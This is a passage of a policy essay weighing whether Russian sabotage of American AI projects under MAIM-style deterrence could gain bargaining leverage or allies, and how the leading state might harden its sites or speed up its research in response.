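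Russia could instead use the time gained through sabotage to bargain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which China, far behind, threatens war unless American AI development stops. The United States lets China verify that American development is moving slowly, and China may also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. A state that far behind could hardly expect better terms. Russia could also openly threaten war, but it lacks the economic weight that makes China impossible for Washington to ignore, and it is not the main competitor. Negotiations also take longer than the delay most sabotage would cause. The first Soviet–American agreement to limit nuclear missiles took two and a half years to negotiate.

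Russia might also look for allies. Many countries have reason to fear an American or Chinese monopoly on superintelligence, and a coalition that demanded limits would be harder to dismiss than Russia alone. But many of those countries use American models or want American data centres on their territory, so attacks that cut off their services would make them less willing to join. China could reward Russia for slowing the Americans, for example with advanced chips, but it would have little reason to do so once Russia had already caused the delay.

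### Would sabotage make the leader hurry?

A leader that expects sabotage can make its AI programme harder to damage. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and defending parts of it, keeping spare capacity, and promising not to attack China's programme. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for the United States to be able to absorb an attack and carry on. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive option, in which the United States also conceals its progress and commits to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

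Hendrycks and colleagues argue that under MAIM, states should avoid heavily protecting their AI projects, because each side's vulnerability reassures the other. The United States might conceivably accept this if China did too. But it would have no reason to leave its data centres exposed for Russia's benefit, and every successful act of sabotage would strengthen the case for protecting them.

Protection takes time and money, so it would slow the leader somewhat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the burden to be heavy, because defending against every kind of attack would compete with research for resources. But the leader would bear that burden only once, and the protection would make every later attack harder for the saboteur.

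It is harder to predict whether the leader would also speed up its research. Mazarr and his colleagues argue that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike could then prevent them from striking, which gives a threatened leader a reason to hurry. Domestic politics might add to the pressure. In late 2026 senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly discussing limits on how fast they should advance. A fire traced to Russian intelligence would make it easier for their opponents to present any such limit as surrender. But a serious attack might instead slow research by frightening investors or persuading officials to pause while they secured the sites.

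Hardening AI projects against hackers and saboteurs could also make the contest more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to such attacks, this kind of deterrence would depend on missiles alone. China might still have other ways to pressure the United States, such as trade or its position near Taiwan's chip factories. Russia would have fewer, and if it truly feared American AI, it would be left with nuclear threats, which have rarely persuaded anyone to give up something important.
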